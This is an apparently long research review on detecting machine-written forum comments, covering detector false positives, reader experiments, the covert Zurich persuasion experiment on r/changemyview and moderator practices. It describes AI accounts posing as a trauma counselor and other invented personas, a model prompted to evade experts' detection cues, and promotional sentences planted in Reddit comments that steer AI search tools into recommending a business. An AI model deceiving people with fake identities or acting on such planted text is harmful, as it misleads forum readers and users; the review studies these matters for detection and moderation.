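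The bigger limitation is the detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize text from GPT-2, so we can't tell from the result whether current detectors are biased against autistic writers. But the old detector may still be in use. When the researchers tried a free detection website, it gave the same texts the same scores as the old detector, to two decimal places. A forum member who pastes a comment into a free checker may unknowingly be using a model from before ChatGPT.

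The kind of writing can affect a detector's result more than who wrote it. A version of this detector flagged 93% of the human manuscripts in the study by Park and colleagues, but under 2% of the Reddit posts. The two studies set the threshold differently, which may explain part of the gap.

### Why older text is the cleanest test

To measure false positives, researchers need text they know a person wrote. Very few people used language models for everyday writing before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a detector that flags earlier text is almost always wrong. The Reddit posts in the autism study date from 2010 to 2024, so some of the flagged ones could be machine-written.

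In a study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–15, so their false-positive rates on this kind of text are probably below 1%. Of 336 originals from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram flagged 2% of those in chemistry and 27% in theology. Much of the increase may come from scholars using AI, in which case the detectors were right, but it may also come from changes in how scholars write. No one can tell which explanation applies to which flagged abstract. Counting every flag as an error would therefore make the detectors look very inaccurate, while counting none would assume that they never make errors.

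Even with older text, a detector's false-positive rate depends on which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that Pangram's false-positive rate on older admissions essays was very low when only the "AI" label counted, but much higher when "Mixed" also counted. GPTZero showed the same pattern.

Measuring a detector's false positives on old human text becomes less informative as people pick up phrases from models. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human text from 2021, and the average human score has since moved half a standard deviation toward the machine average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the detector would wrongly flag about 3.4% of current human comments, but a test on the 2021 text would still show 1%.

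There is little direct evidence that recent human writing has come to resemble the style detectors flag. Park and colleagues found that professional editing changed most detectors' scores less in manuscripts from 2023–25 than in earlier ones. For Fast-DetectGPT, the average change was about two-thirds smaller. They suggest that human writing has shifted in this way, but the same pattern could appear if writers had already polished their drafts with AI, leaving editors less to do.

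Old texts can also contain clues that current comments lack. When Desai and colleagues changed the years in old documents, three strong models were barely affected, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash switched 29 of its 190 verdicts on who had the ideas to "AI" and one to "human". A detector that treats an old date as a sign of a human author will look more reliable on old text than it is on new text. Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the three barely affected models, still flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, compared with 0.01% of older texts known to be human. The flagged recent articles may be human-written texts that Carbon misjudged or machine-written texts that Pangram missed.

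Recording people as they write would supply newer text of known origin. Perrone and Romano describe AITDNA, a collection of logged sessions of people writing with a model. People may not write in a recorded session as they would in a forum argument, but researchers know which words the volunteers wrote.

### What each error costs

A single missed comment usually does little harm. Someone may waste time replying to it or believe an invented answer, but moderators can still remove it if better evidence turns up. The harm is greater when one operator posts many such comments. Dawkins and colleagues worry mainly about campaigns that fake widespread support for a position. Each post in such a campaign can be accurate and polite, yet together they mislead readers about how many people hold the view.

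A wrongly banned member may lose years of contacts and standing in a community, and usually has no drafts to offer as proof. Even an accusation that fails can do harm. The writer whose prize-nominated story *Granta* checked with Claude was cleared of misconduct and won, but only after a public dispute. In a 2023 survey cited by Chambers and Kelley, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and the figure was twice as high for Black teenagers as for white and Latino ones. These figures are self-reported, and the accusations may have come from teachers' suspicions as well as from software.

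The relative costs determine how strong the evidence needs to be. If a wrongful penalty is $k$ times as bad as a missed comment, a moderator should impose it only when the odds that a machine wrote the comment are above $k$ to 1. For a base rate $b$, true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$, that requires

$$\frac{t}{f} > k\,\frac{1-b}{b}$$

Suppose that 2% of comments are machine-written and the detector catches 60% of them. If a wrongful ban is 20 times as bad as a miss, the false-positive rate must be below about 0.06% for a flag alone to justify a ban. If a flag only hides the comment until a moderator reviews it, wrongly hiding one might be just twice as bad as a miss, and a rate of 0.6% would be low enough. A detector can therefore be good enough for choosing which comments to review but far too unreliable for banning people. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that their own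 detectors should not be used for automated bans and that a person should review any punishment.

Active members are more likely to be falsely flagged because a detector checks more of their comments. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who posts 500 comments has a 39% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. In practice, the errors probably concentrate on people whose usual style resembles a model's. Fewer members would then be falsely flagged, but those who are would be flagged repeatedly, and a moderator could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation that their comments are machine-written.

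Frequent accusations can also change how a community judges new posts. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied a year of activity on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge whether images and videos are real. On posts where the submitter knew the answer, the community was right 72% of the time. Its errors leaned toward calling real media AI-generated, and that tendency grew over the year as members became more suspicious. A discussion forum might not change in the same way, since r/RealOrAI exists to make such judgments and deals with images and videos. If it did, members would spend more time defending their own writing, and correct accusations would be easier to dismiss as false alarms.

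## Experiments with human readers

Most people who try to tell machine-written text from human text do little better than guessing, but a few do far better. In one experiment, five people who regularly write with language models judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. Practice seems to be the main difference, though none of these experiments tested such practiced readers on short forum comments.

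### Real Reddit threads beside generated ones

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people two versions of a Reddit discussion side by side and asked which was human. The real threads dated from December 2023 and covered everyday subjects such as quick meals, hockey and the afterlife. For the generated version, the researchers kept the original post, usernames, reply order and approximate comment lengths, and replaced only the comments' wording. GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B generated the comments one at a time, with the thread so far as input. The researchers prompted the model to give opinions instead of help, avoid openly agreeing with others, and include some typos.

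After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, 203 participants and 1,205 judgments remained. Participants chose the human thread 61% of the time. They were right 66% of the time against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama, which the researchers suggest writes in a less polished style.

Readers chose correctly in 61% of the pairs, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.61. If their impressions followed bell curves, they would be right about 58% of the time when judging one thread at a time.

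Longer threads did not reliably help participants identify the machine-written comments. Participants saw between 1 and 16 comments, and only the 8-comment threads were significantly easier than single comments. According to the study's regression, a typical participant would be right 60% of the time with one GPT-4o comment, 75% with eight and 66% with sixteen. For Llama the figures are 49%, 66% and 55%, so participants shown a single comment were guessing, even with the real comment next to it. Readers may have tired of the longest threads, which would explain the lower accuracy at sixteen comments.

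Afterwards, the participants described what had given the machine away. The researchers classified the answers of the 58 who had been right at least 80% of the time:

| Cue | Share of these readers who named it |
|---|---|
| Formal, overly polished or robotic wording | 49% |
| Too few typos and too little slang | 21% |
| Too much agreement, or no personality | 19% |
| Too much explanation | 16% |
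| Politeness | 14% |
| Repetitive language | 14% |
| Long replies | 14% |
| No sarcasm, irony or humor | 12% |
| No personal opinions or experience | 12% |

These figures come from the paper's table, but in its text the 49% is the figure for tone. The complaint about length is odd because the comments in both versions were about the same length. Perhaps the generated ones felt long because they had less content in the same number of words.

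The 58 readers were probably not much more skilled than the rest. Each participant made about six judgments. If everyone had the same 61% chance of being right each time, about 50 of the 203 would have got at least five right by luck. The table therefore probably shows what ordinary readers notice rather than how experts judge comments.

Readers find it harder to tell generated posts from human ones when the model has been further trained on real posts. *BluePrint* (Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi and colleagues, 2025) paired real posts about Canadian politics from the social network Bluesky with generated ones. People picked out the human post 71.9% of the time when the other post came from the most convincing ordinary model, but only 56.0% of the time when it came from a 7-billion-parameter model further trained on Bluesky users' posts.

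### Posts without a human version beside them

Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) reported an even lower score in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*. They showed 1,095 people two discussion threads, each with five replies, and asked them to click on every reply they thought a bot had written. The replies came from an earlier experiment in which 36 people and 30 bots, running on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, talked to one another. Participants classified 42% of the replies correctly. Only two people got all ten right, about as many as would be expected from random guessing.

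How a score below 50% compares with guessing depends on the mix of replies. Bots had written 2,566 of the 3,025 replies in the source collection, or 85%, so calling every reply human would score 15% and calling every reply a bot's would score 85%. Participants tended to assume that a reply was human, which lowered their scores considerably with this mix. The human replies were also unusual, because the people in the earlier experiment had been playing assigned characters. Those people had tried to identify the bots while talking with them and were also right 42% of the time.

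In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) took six human-written posts from before 2020 and had them edited by either Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest writing model in these reader tests, or Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Each of 214 participants read one human post and three edited ones. The researchers first asked how trustworthy the posts were, and only later whether a person had written each one without AI.

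Participants answered correctly 49.1% of the time and chose "don't know" 13.2% of the time. They showed some skill, though the score again looks like guessing. They said AI was involved in 43% of the edited posts and only 22% of the human ones. The score was low because three-quarters of the posts were edited and participants usually assumed that a person had written those. If half the posts had been human, participants who gave a definite answer would have been right about 62% of the time, close to the result for Reddit threads.

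Readers noticed Claude's edits 49% of the time and Gemma's 37% of the time. Asking the models not to sound like AI did not make their edits harder to spot. Readers spotted 45% of those posts, compared with 39% when the prompt only asked for the post to be refined. Since the models only edited human drafts, fully generated posts might have been easier to recognize.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above chance. In one study, 565 people performed at chance when judging whether social media accounts were bots. In another, readers of restaurant reviews were right 53.2% of the time.

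That count may understate readers' ability, because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one judged. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy program recognized AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but two people are too few to count as clearly above chance by this method.

### Readers who write with language models

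In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge whether a human or a model had written nonfiction articles of up to 1,000 words. The human articles came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each one, a model wrote another with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. The freelancers read one article at a time and explained each decision in a paragraph.

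The first batch contained 30 human articles and 30 by GPT-4o. Four of the readers rarely or never used language models, or did not use them for writing. Between them they flagged 57% of the machine articles as machine-written, but also 52% of the human ones, and they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. A fifth reader, who edited machine-written text every day, was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience. On average, the five experts flagged 92.7% of the machine articles and 3.3% of the human ones.

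The experts then judged four more batches of 60 articles, with no feedback on their mistakes. The table gives the number of machine-written articles each expert caught, out of 30 in each batch.

| Writer of the machine articles | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 | 29 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 24 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 30 |
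| GPT-4o, reworded | 30 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| o1-pro | 29 | 27 | 5 | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| o1-pro, disguised | 27 | 26 | 0 | 30 | 28 | 30 |

By majority vote, the experts caught 149 of the 150 machine articles and wrongly flagged none of the 150 human ones. Rewording made no difference to the experts as a group. For the last batch, the researchers asked the experts what they looked for, compiled the answers into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to avoid everything in it. Four experts still caught at least 26 of the 30 machine articles, though their confidence fell and one wrongly flagged 7 human articles. Expert 3, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, caught none of them.

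The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They knew which words models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. The inexperienced readers also thought that people wrote more grammatically than machines, and they treated a neutral tone as evidence of AI. One expert noticed the names that models invented. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones.

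The guidebook did not capture everything the experts could do. When Russell and colleagues gave it to GPT-4o and used the model as a detector, the best version caught 78% of the machine-written articles overall but only one of the 30 disguised ones.

### Why some readers guess and others are nearly always right

Experience with machine-written text seems to matter most. The inexperienced readers and the experts judged the same first batch of articles, so length and subject can't explain the difference between them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that short lessons raised accuracy only to about 55% in earlier experiments. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers judging news items improved over the first 15 to 20 judgments, then got worse after about 30 and increasingly answered "fake".

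There is still little evidence that experience with AI assistants helps readers spot machine-written text. It comes largely from five people whose work involves editing and writing, and they may just be unusually attentive readers. Bouleimen and colleagues also asked their 203 participants how much they used AI assistants. The answers could help settle the question, but the paper doesn't report them.

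Majority voting improved the experts' results from very good to nearly perfect. Across all five batches, individual experts missed between 3% and 41% of the machine articles. If their mistakes were independent, at least three of them would miss the same article about 1% of the time, close to the one miss in 150. Voting helps much less when each reader is close to guessing. Five readers like the inexperienced ones would catch 62% of machine articles by majority vote and wrongly flag 53% of human ones. Voting also can't correct a bias that readers share, such as the growing suspicion of real media that Elmas found on r/RealOrAI.

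Comparing two texts helps readers only a little. In the Reddit experiment, having the human thread for comparison added about three percentage points to accuracy, by the bell-curve estimate above. The mix of human and machine texts can change the reported accuracy far more, as it did for the 42% and 49% results. A better measure of skill is how much more often readers call machine text machine-written than they do human text. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which readers correctly identified 67% of human texts and 32% of machine ones. These readers were about equally likely to suspect either kind, so they had essentially no ability to tell them apart.

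Length probably matters more to experts than to beginners, who don't know what to look for in the extra text. Many of the experts' clues, such as invented quotations and vague, optimistic conclusions, rarely fit in a forum comment. As a rough guess, an expert who did as well as the group did on the GPT-4o articles would be right about 68% of the time on a 50-word comment. This assumes that the articles averaged 600 words and that a reader's evidence grows with length as it does for detectors that average over tokens.

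Short machine-written answers can be easy to recognize when nobody tries to disguise them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded copying and pasting while people answered an online survey about drones. On one open question, the median length was 31 words for suspected AI answers and 12 for the others. Two researchers rated how likely each participant was to have used AI. Of the participants they suspected, 80% had also pasted text suspiciously or admitted using AI, while 6 had done neither. The researchers missed 11 others who had done at least one of these.

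Xu and Malkin never learned for certain who had used AI, so these figures measure agreement between two kinds of evidence. The raters could also compare many answers to the same questions, an advantage forum readers usually lack. A machine-written reply might stand out for the same reason in a thread where dozens of people answer one question.

### Which experiments resemble reading a forum

Someone scrolling through a forum reads one comment at a time, has no human version to compare it with, and is usually thinking about the subject. The LinkedIn experiment comes closest to these conditions because participants read the posts before anyone asked them about AI. But they eventually had to consider each post's origin, which a forum reader may never do. One small study in Ramos's review suggests that advance warning matters. Participants chatted with either a person or a machine, and 85% of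 judgments were right when they knew beforehand that they might be talking to a machine, compared with 52% without the warning.

The experiment with simulated discussions was laid out like a forum, so participants could read each reply in the context of the thread, but it had a far higher share of bots than a typical forum. The side-by-side tests of Reddit threads and Bluesky posts used realistic text but gave readers a comparison that no forum provides. The expert study is closer to a panel reviewing a suspicious essay. Russell and colleagues say they can't make claims about social media posts and consider human review too slow for forum moderation. They paid the experts about $2 per article.

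When few comments involve AI, readers' suspicions are unreliable, as are detectors' flags. If 2% of a forum's comments involved AI and readers were as accurate as the LinkedIn participants, only about 4% of the comments they suspected would involve AI. If a single expert did as well on comments as on the GPT-4o articles, about a third of their suspicions would be right. The expert panel mistook none of the 150 human articles for AI, but with so small a sample, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, about half of its accusations on such a forum would be wrong.

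Forum readers have some advantages over the people in these experiments. They can look through a commenter's earlier posts and may know how that person usually writes. Experienced moderators also see far more suspicious comments than a volunteer who reads four posts for a study.

### What older models can tell us about current ones

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 is older than the models that Desai and colleagues tested in November 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In these experiments, most readers couldn't reliably recognize machine-written social media posts, even though the models that wrote them are now well behind the best. Anyone can still download and run some of these models, including Llama 3, so this remains a practical problem whatever newer models are like.

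Newer models aren't necessarily harder for readers to recognize. People recognized GPT-4o more often than Llama 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than the much smaller Gemma. More polished writing can stand out in a casual discussion. Ordinary readers also had so little skill that newer models can't reduce their accuracy much further.

Because experts start out more accurate, their accuracy can fall further when a new model appears. Expert 3 identified at least 26 of 30 AI-written articles in each of the first three batches, but only 5 when o1-pro wrote them. The other four experts adapted without training, which suggests that relying on varied clues makes a reader less vulnerable to a new model. Clues can also go out of date. Russell and colleagues' summary of the experts' clues lists avoiding dashes as a trait of AI text, but many forum members now treat the use of dashes as the best-known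 sign of AI.

Practiced readers may still be able to notice many signs of machine writing in the output of current models, at least in long texts. The best detectors still recognize most long machine-written documents, and the classifier that Pagan and colleagues trained could recognize many machine-written social media replies. But some of the differences that software finds may be too subtle or too spread out for people to see. A direct test would ask people who use current models every day to judge single forum comments, a small share of them written by those models and the rest by humans.

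## Reports from real forums: covert machine commenters and the moderators who look for them

In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began posting machine-written comments on a Reddit debate forum without telling its members, its moderators or Reddit. They continued for about four months, and the moderators learned of it only when the researchers wrote to them. Unlike the participants in the reader experiments, the forum's members did not know they were being tested.

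### The Zurich experiment

The forum, r/changemyview, has nearly 4 million subscribers. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider or modify it. The researchers explain in their unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), that many earlier persuasion experiments relied on paid participants who knew someone was observing them.

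A program skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three methods. The "generic" method gave the models only the post. The "personalized" method added the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. For the "community aligned" method, the researchers had retrained GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the program generated 16 candidate replies and had a model choose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful content, and it appeared on the forum after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes.

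404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* revealed that the instructions for guessing users' personal details falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

*‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that the researchers disclosed 34 accounts, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total number of comments at 1,783. The accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counselor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed an archive of 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a first-person identity or experience.

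### How it came to light

The researchers disclosed the study to the moderators on March 17, 2025. Logan MacGregor, who had just joined the moderation team, found the message early that morning. In Community Signal's podcast interview *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*, he says the researchers readily answered the moderators' questions and handed over their list of accounts and their ethics documents. The moderators then filed a complaint with the university, asking for an apology, stricter oversight and a commitment to oppose publication.

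The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plans in 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. The moderators also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in the approved plan to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

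In response to the complaint, the committee said that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but the university considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on April 26 in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on members.

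Two days later, Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned all the accounts. The university opened an investigation and promised to coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The researchers decided not to publish and later apologized. MacGregor thought they had meant well, though he says most of his fellow moderators disagreed. The moderators kept the researchers' names private, and MacGregor removed a death threat from the discussion.

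### Whether anyone noticed

At least one member suspected an account, although the researchers' draft says that members "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. MacGregor, who later became a moderator, noticed that the account was a bot. He first took it for a foreign government's disinformation campaign, although its comments made little sense as propaganda. He didn't report it, and later regretted that.

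Other members may also have kept their suspicions to themselves. The moderators' announcement told members they could discuss the fake accounts there without breaking the forum's Rule 3, which suggests that the rule normally discourages such accusations. The lack of public complaints is therefore poor evidence that the comments fooled everyone. According to MacGregor, however, the moderators knew nothing about the campaign until the researchers wrote to them.

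Reddit did better, removing 21 of the 34 accounts. MacGregor says it had hidden many of them before their comments could appear. It isn't clear how Reddit identified them. It may have relied on how the accounts behaved rather than on what they wrote, and nobody has explained why it didn't remove the other 13.

The researchers' comments were also few, about 15 a day in a forum that MacGregor says receives tens of thousands. If the total was 20,000 a day, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 200 human comments each day while finding at most 15 machine-written ones.

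Half of the archived comments were between 200 and 256 words long, which would have given a good detector plenty of text. The best models of 2026 are very accurate on other texts of about that length. The archive could therefore be a useful test of current detectors, since it contains comments that people posted covertly rather than imitations made for a benchmark. Its main drawback is that newer models may have been trained on it.

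Jaidka and Ahmed found that the comments also argued in a distinctive way. They had a language model label each comment and estimated that 75% appealed to outside sources, 65% to personal experience, and 93% contained some disagreement or correction. In earlier studies of the same forum, most human counterarguments made no appeal to authority. The comparison is rough because the human comments came from other threads, and longer comments have more room for every kind of appeal. Even if the difference is real, a moderator could hardly remove a comment for citing evidence and relevant experience, which are normally signs of a good contribution.

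### Why the persuasion figures are weak

The researchers reported that their comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

| Method | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

These rates come from only 478 of the 1,061 posts on which the accounts had commented. The researchers excluded the other 55%, which had been deleted, and the draft doesn't make clear whether they also excluded deleted posts from the human baseline. If people were more likely to delete posts when they had lost interest in the discussion, excluding those posts would raise the success rate. Over the whole campaign, the 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, or 7.7%. That is well above the human baseline but about half the average of the three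 methods in the table. Some of the difference could also come from comments that Reddit had hidden.

The baseline includes every direct reply by a human to an original post, however careless, while each machine-written comment was chosen from 16 drafts. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing their methods with individual members. The personalized method did better than 98% of experts, defined as members with at least 30 earlier deltas. But the experts' results covered the previous year, when they could comment on any post, including posts about current events that the program would have skipped. The researchers checked that their results held across topics and after adjusting for how quickly a comment appeared.

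A delta is also a modest measure of persuasion. The draft's example is a member who thanks a commenter for raising factors the member had overlooked. That member may hold nearly the same opinion the next day, and the researchers did not follow up to check. Alpert and Adams add that the researchers did not control for bots or trolls, so some of the accounts they persuaded may have been bots.

Even if the deltas reflect real changes of mind, they don't show that the models argued better than humans. Many comments relied on invented experiences, and a reader who believed the trauma counselor was real had a reason to defer to her. Personalization made no measurable difference. The community-aligned method, which used a model trained to match the style of the forum's successful comments, did worst of the three.

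### What moderators look for

*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) reports interviews with 15 Reddit moderators about machine-written posts, conducted in the summer of 2023, more than a year before the Zurich experiment. Together they moderated more than 100 forums, the largest with over 32 million members. The researchers chose forums that restricted AI, so the interviews don't represent Reddit as a whole. At the time, 4% of the forums they examined had rules mentioning AI, rising to 20% among the largest 1%.

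Twelve of the moderators looked for patterns in the text, such as certain words, phrases or ways of organizing an answer. Lloyd and colleagues withheld the specific signs to avoid helping people evade detection. Six moderators considered the account's history. One sign was a polished post from someone whose replies in the same thread read quite differently.

Some signs depended on knowing the forum well. An AskHistorians moderator said that regular contributors have a recognizable way of explaining history to non-experts, which machine-written answers lacked. A moderator of r/museum said they would be suspicious of a 16th-century French painter nobody had heard of. A general-purpose detector would have no information about a forum's habits unless someone supplied examples. But factual errors are probably a weaker clue now than in 2023, because models have become more accurate.

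Six moderators also pasted posts into outside detectors, but none of the tools was reliable enough to automate enforcement. On r/WritingPrompts, where members write short fiction, one tool flagged every poem as machine-written. An r/changemyview moderator said the team used several kinds of evidence and always tried to talk to the user.

All this takes time. An AskHistorians moderator complained that someone can paste a long answer in seconds, while a moderator has to read all of it before deciding. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where members ask for simple explanations, said the team sometimes watched a suspected user for a while to avoid banning someone who hadn't used AI.

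Most of the moderators were confident in the signs they used, but Lloyd and colleagues worried that the moderators were unaware of possible bias. Moderators seldom find out whether a decision was right, because an accused poster may leave whether or not the accusation was true. A moderator of r/news said the team removed the obvious cases, "but there has to be a lot that we're missing." Lloyd and colleagues classed both r/changemyview moderators they interviewed as having low concern about AI. One expected AI to make trolling easier but not to cause the team much trouble. The Zurich accounts, which weren't trolling, later operated on r/changemyview for months.

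### False accusations at AskHistorians

Gilbert (2026) studies online communities and moderates AskHistorians, a forum that allows some uses of AI but expects expert answers. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, she writes that moderators used to spend their time judging whether contributors had the necessary expertise, and that they now also have to judge whether a person wrote the answer.

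Members of the forum increasingly accuse one another of being bots or using AI. Gilbert says the forum does attract AI-powered bots, but they are rarely the ones people accuse. The targets are often real experts, and one was a famous historian who had contributed for years. She also says members often accuse people with disabilities and people learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries. The moderators remove every public accusation, which protects innocent contributors but also means an outsider reading the forum would see less suspicion than its members feel.

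Gilbert admits that the moderators have also banned real people they mistook for bots, and that some people left after a false accusation. Members can appeal, but she doesn't say how many bans the moderators have reversed, and that number wouldn't include anyone who left without appealing.

Gilbert also points out that Reddit's voting system favors early answers because they have longer to collect votes. Someone using a model can post a plausible reply before a historian has finished checking sources. AskHistorians therefore removes weak answers quickly to leave room for better ones. If the moderators waited until they were certain a machine had written an answer, thousands of people might read it first, so they have an incentive to act on evidence too weak to justify a ban.

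### Marketing that targets chatbots

Companies have a growing reason to plant comments on forums. When someone asks a chatbot to recommend a product, it may search the web and repeat what it finds on Reddit. Marketers call influencing these answers AI-engine optimization. Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University studied how easily it can work (404 Media, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*). In their tests, AI research tools cited sites with user-written content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, in about half the answers.

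The researchers added promotional text to copies of Reddit comments and fed them to the tools in a simulation, without posting anything on Reddit itself. In one test, a 13-word sentence at the end of a comment recommended a restaurant called Sol Azteca for Mexican food near Austin. When a user asked for the best Mexican restaurants in the area, the tool recommended Sol Azteca and linked to the Reddit thread. Triedman explains that the tools tend to favor text that resembles the user's question, so a marketer can word a comment to match questions customers are likely to ask.

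Something similar seems to be happening on live forums. The moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about improving one's health and performance, banned discussion of peptides because so many companies were promoting them. One moderator described a thread in which an apparently ordinary member asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app. After several people had commented, the poster added a link to the app. The moderator believes the app's makers started the thread and used bots to write some of the replies, but offered no proof.

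Detecting machine-written text helps little against this kind of marketing. Thirteen words is about 17 tokens, and Binoculars missed most machine passages that short in the tests described earlier. A marketer can also write a sentence that short by hand. Zhang notes that real customers recommend restaurants too, so a moderator may find nothing objectionable in the comment. The account's other posts may reveal more, particularly if they keep praising the same company.

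A marketer's planted recommendation can also succeed without persuading anyone on the forum, as long as a chatbot finds it, whereas the Zurich comments had to win over the person who started the discussion. The recommendation can even sit in an old thread that no person reads anymore, where forum members would have little chance to notice or report it.

### What moderators' reports leave out

Some moderators believe machine-written posts are very common. A moderator of r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts, guessed in an interview with Wired that up to half of submissions involve AI. *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era* (Boran, 2026) describes similar complaints from other Reddit forums and a temporary ban on posts about language models at r/programming. But Gilbert cites an estimate that only about 5% of Reddit's content is AI-generated.

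These figures may be consistent. A post can "involve" AI even if a person wrote it and a model only corrected the grammar, and r/AmItheAsshole may attract more machine-written stories than a typical forum. But the moderator's figure is a guess, and someone who spends every day looking for machine-written stories may become too suspicious, as the members of r/RealOrAI did.

Counts of discovered cases have a different problem, because they omit people who successfully hide their use of AI. If moderators caught 20 careless users of AI each month and no careful ones, they would report 20 cases whether the forum had 10 careful users or 1,000. Seven of the moderators in the 2023 interviews said that machine-written posts had become less common after they introduced rules against them. The rules may have worked, or people may have become better at hiding their use of AI.

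Discovered cases also give a misleading picture of machine-written comments. If moderators mostly catch accounts that repeat themselves or invent facts, they may conclude that machine-written comments are usually repetitive and wrong, and look even less closely at good comments.

The Zurich experiment partly avoids this problem because the researchers disclosed both the accounts that Reddit had removed and those that had escaped detection. If the list was complete, Reddit caught 21 of 34 accounts, or 62%. The rate may differ for other covert campaigns, since an experienced marketing company might hide its accounts better than academics would, and a careless spammer might do much worse.

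## Evidence from accounts rather than single comments

Reddit removed 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts without explaining how it had identified them. The company can see when an account posts, how old it is, how it votes and which other accounts behave the same way, and moderators can see some of this too. Most of these signs can show that software runs an account or that one operator runs several, but they can't show who worded a particular comment. To judge that, a moderator still needs the text, and many comments from one account are better evidence than a single comment.

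### Signs in an account's behavior

Someone who types 40 words a minute needs five minutes to write a 200-word reply. An account that repeatedly posts such replies within seconds of a new thread is either pasting text or run by software. Posting speed is one of the signs that can lead Reddit to ask an account for proof of a human operator, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Another sign is the hours at which an account posts. A script that posts evenly around the clock would make about a quarter of its comments in any six-hour stretch, while most people stop posting for a stretch to sleep. But operators can easily avoid both signs. The Zurich researchers' program typically waited about 15 minutes before posting, and a script can stop at night.

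An account's history is harder to fake than a single comment. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared account history with text as evidence, using 2,432 Twitter accounts labeled by hand, 43% of them as bots. A classifier that used 24 features, such as the account's age, follower count and the digits in its username, reached an AUROC of 0.977. Another that used 12 features of the profile description and one sample tweet, such as length and the number of links, reached 0.830. Combining the two gave 0.981, so the text added almost nothing.

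These results probably exaggerate how well account history would work on a forum. Of the human accounts, 46% had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, and a typical human account had thousands of followers. The classifier may therefore have partly learned to tell prominent people from obscure accounts, and most forum members are obscure. The text classifier was also crude, since it counted features such as hashtags and exclamation marks in a single tweet. Katyal measured account ages up to January 2018, so the bots apparently date from well before ChatGPT. When Katyal rewrote the bots' tweets to look more human, the history classifier did just as well as before because it didn't use the tweets.

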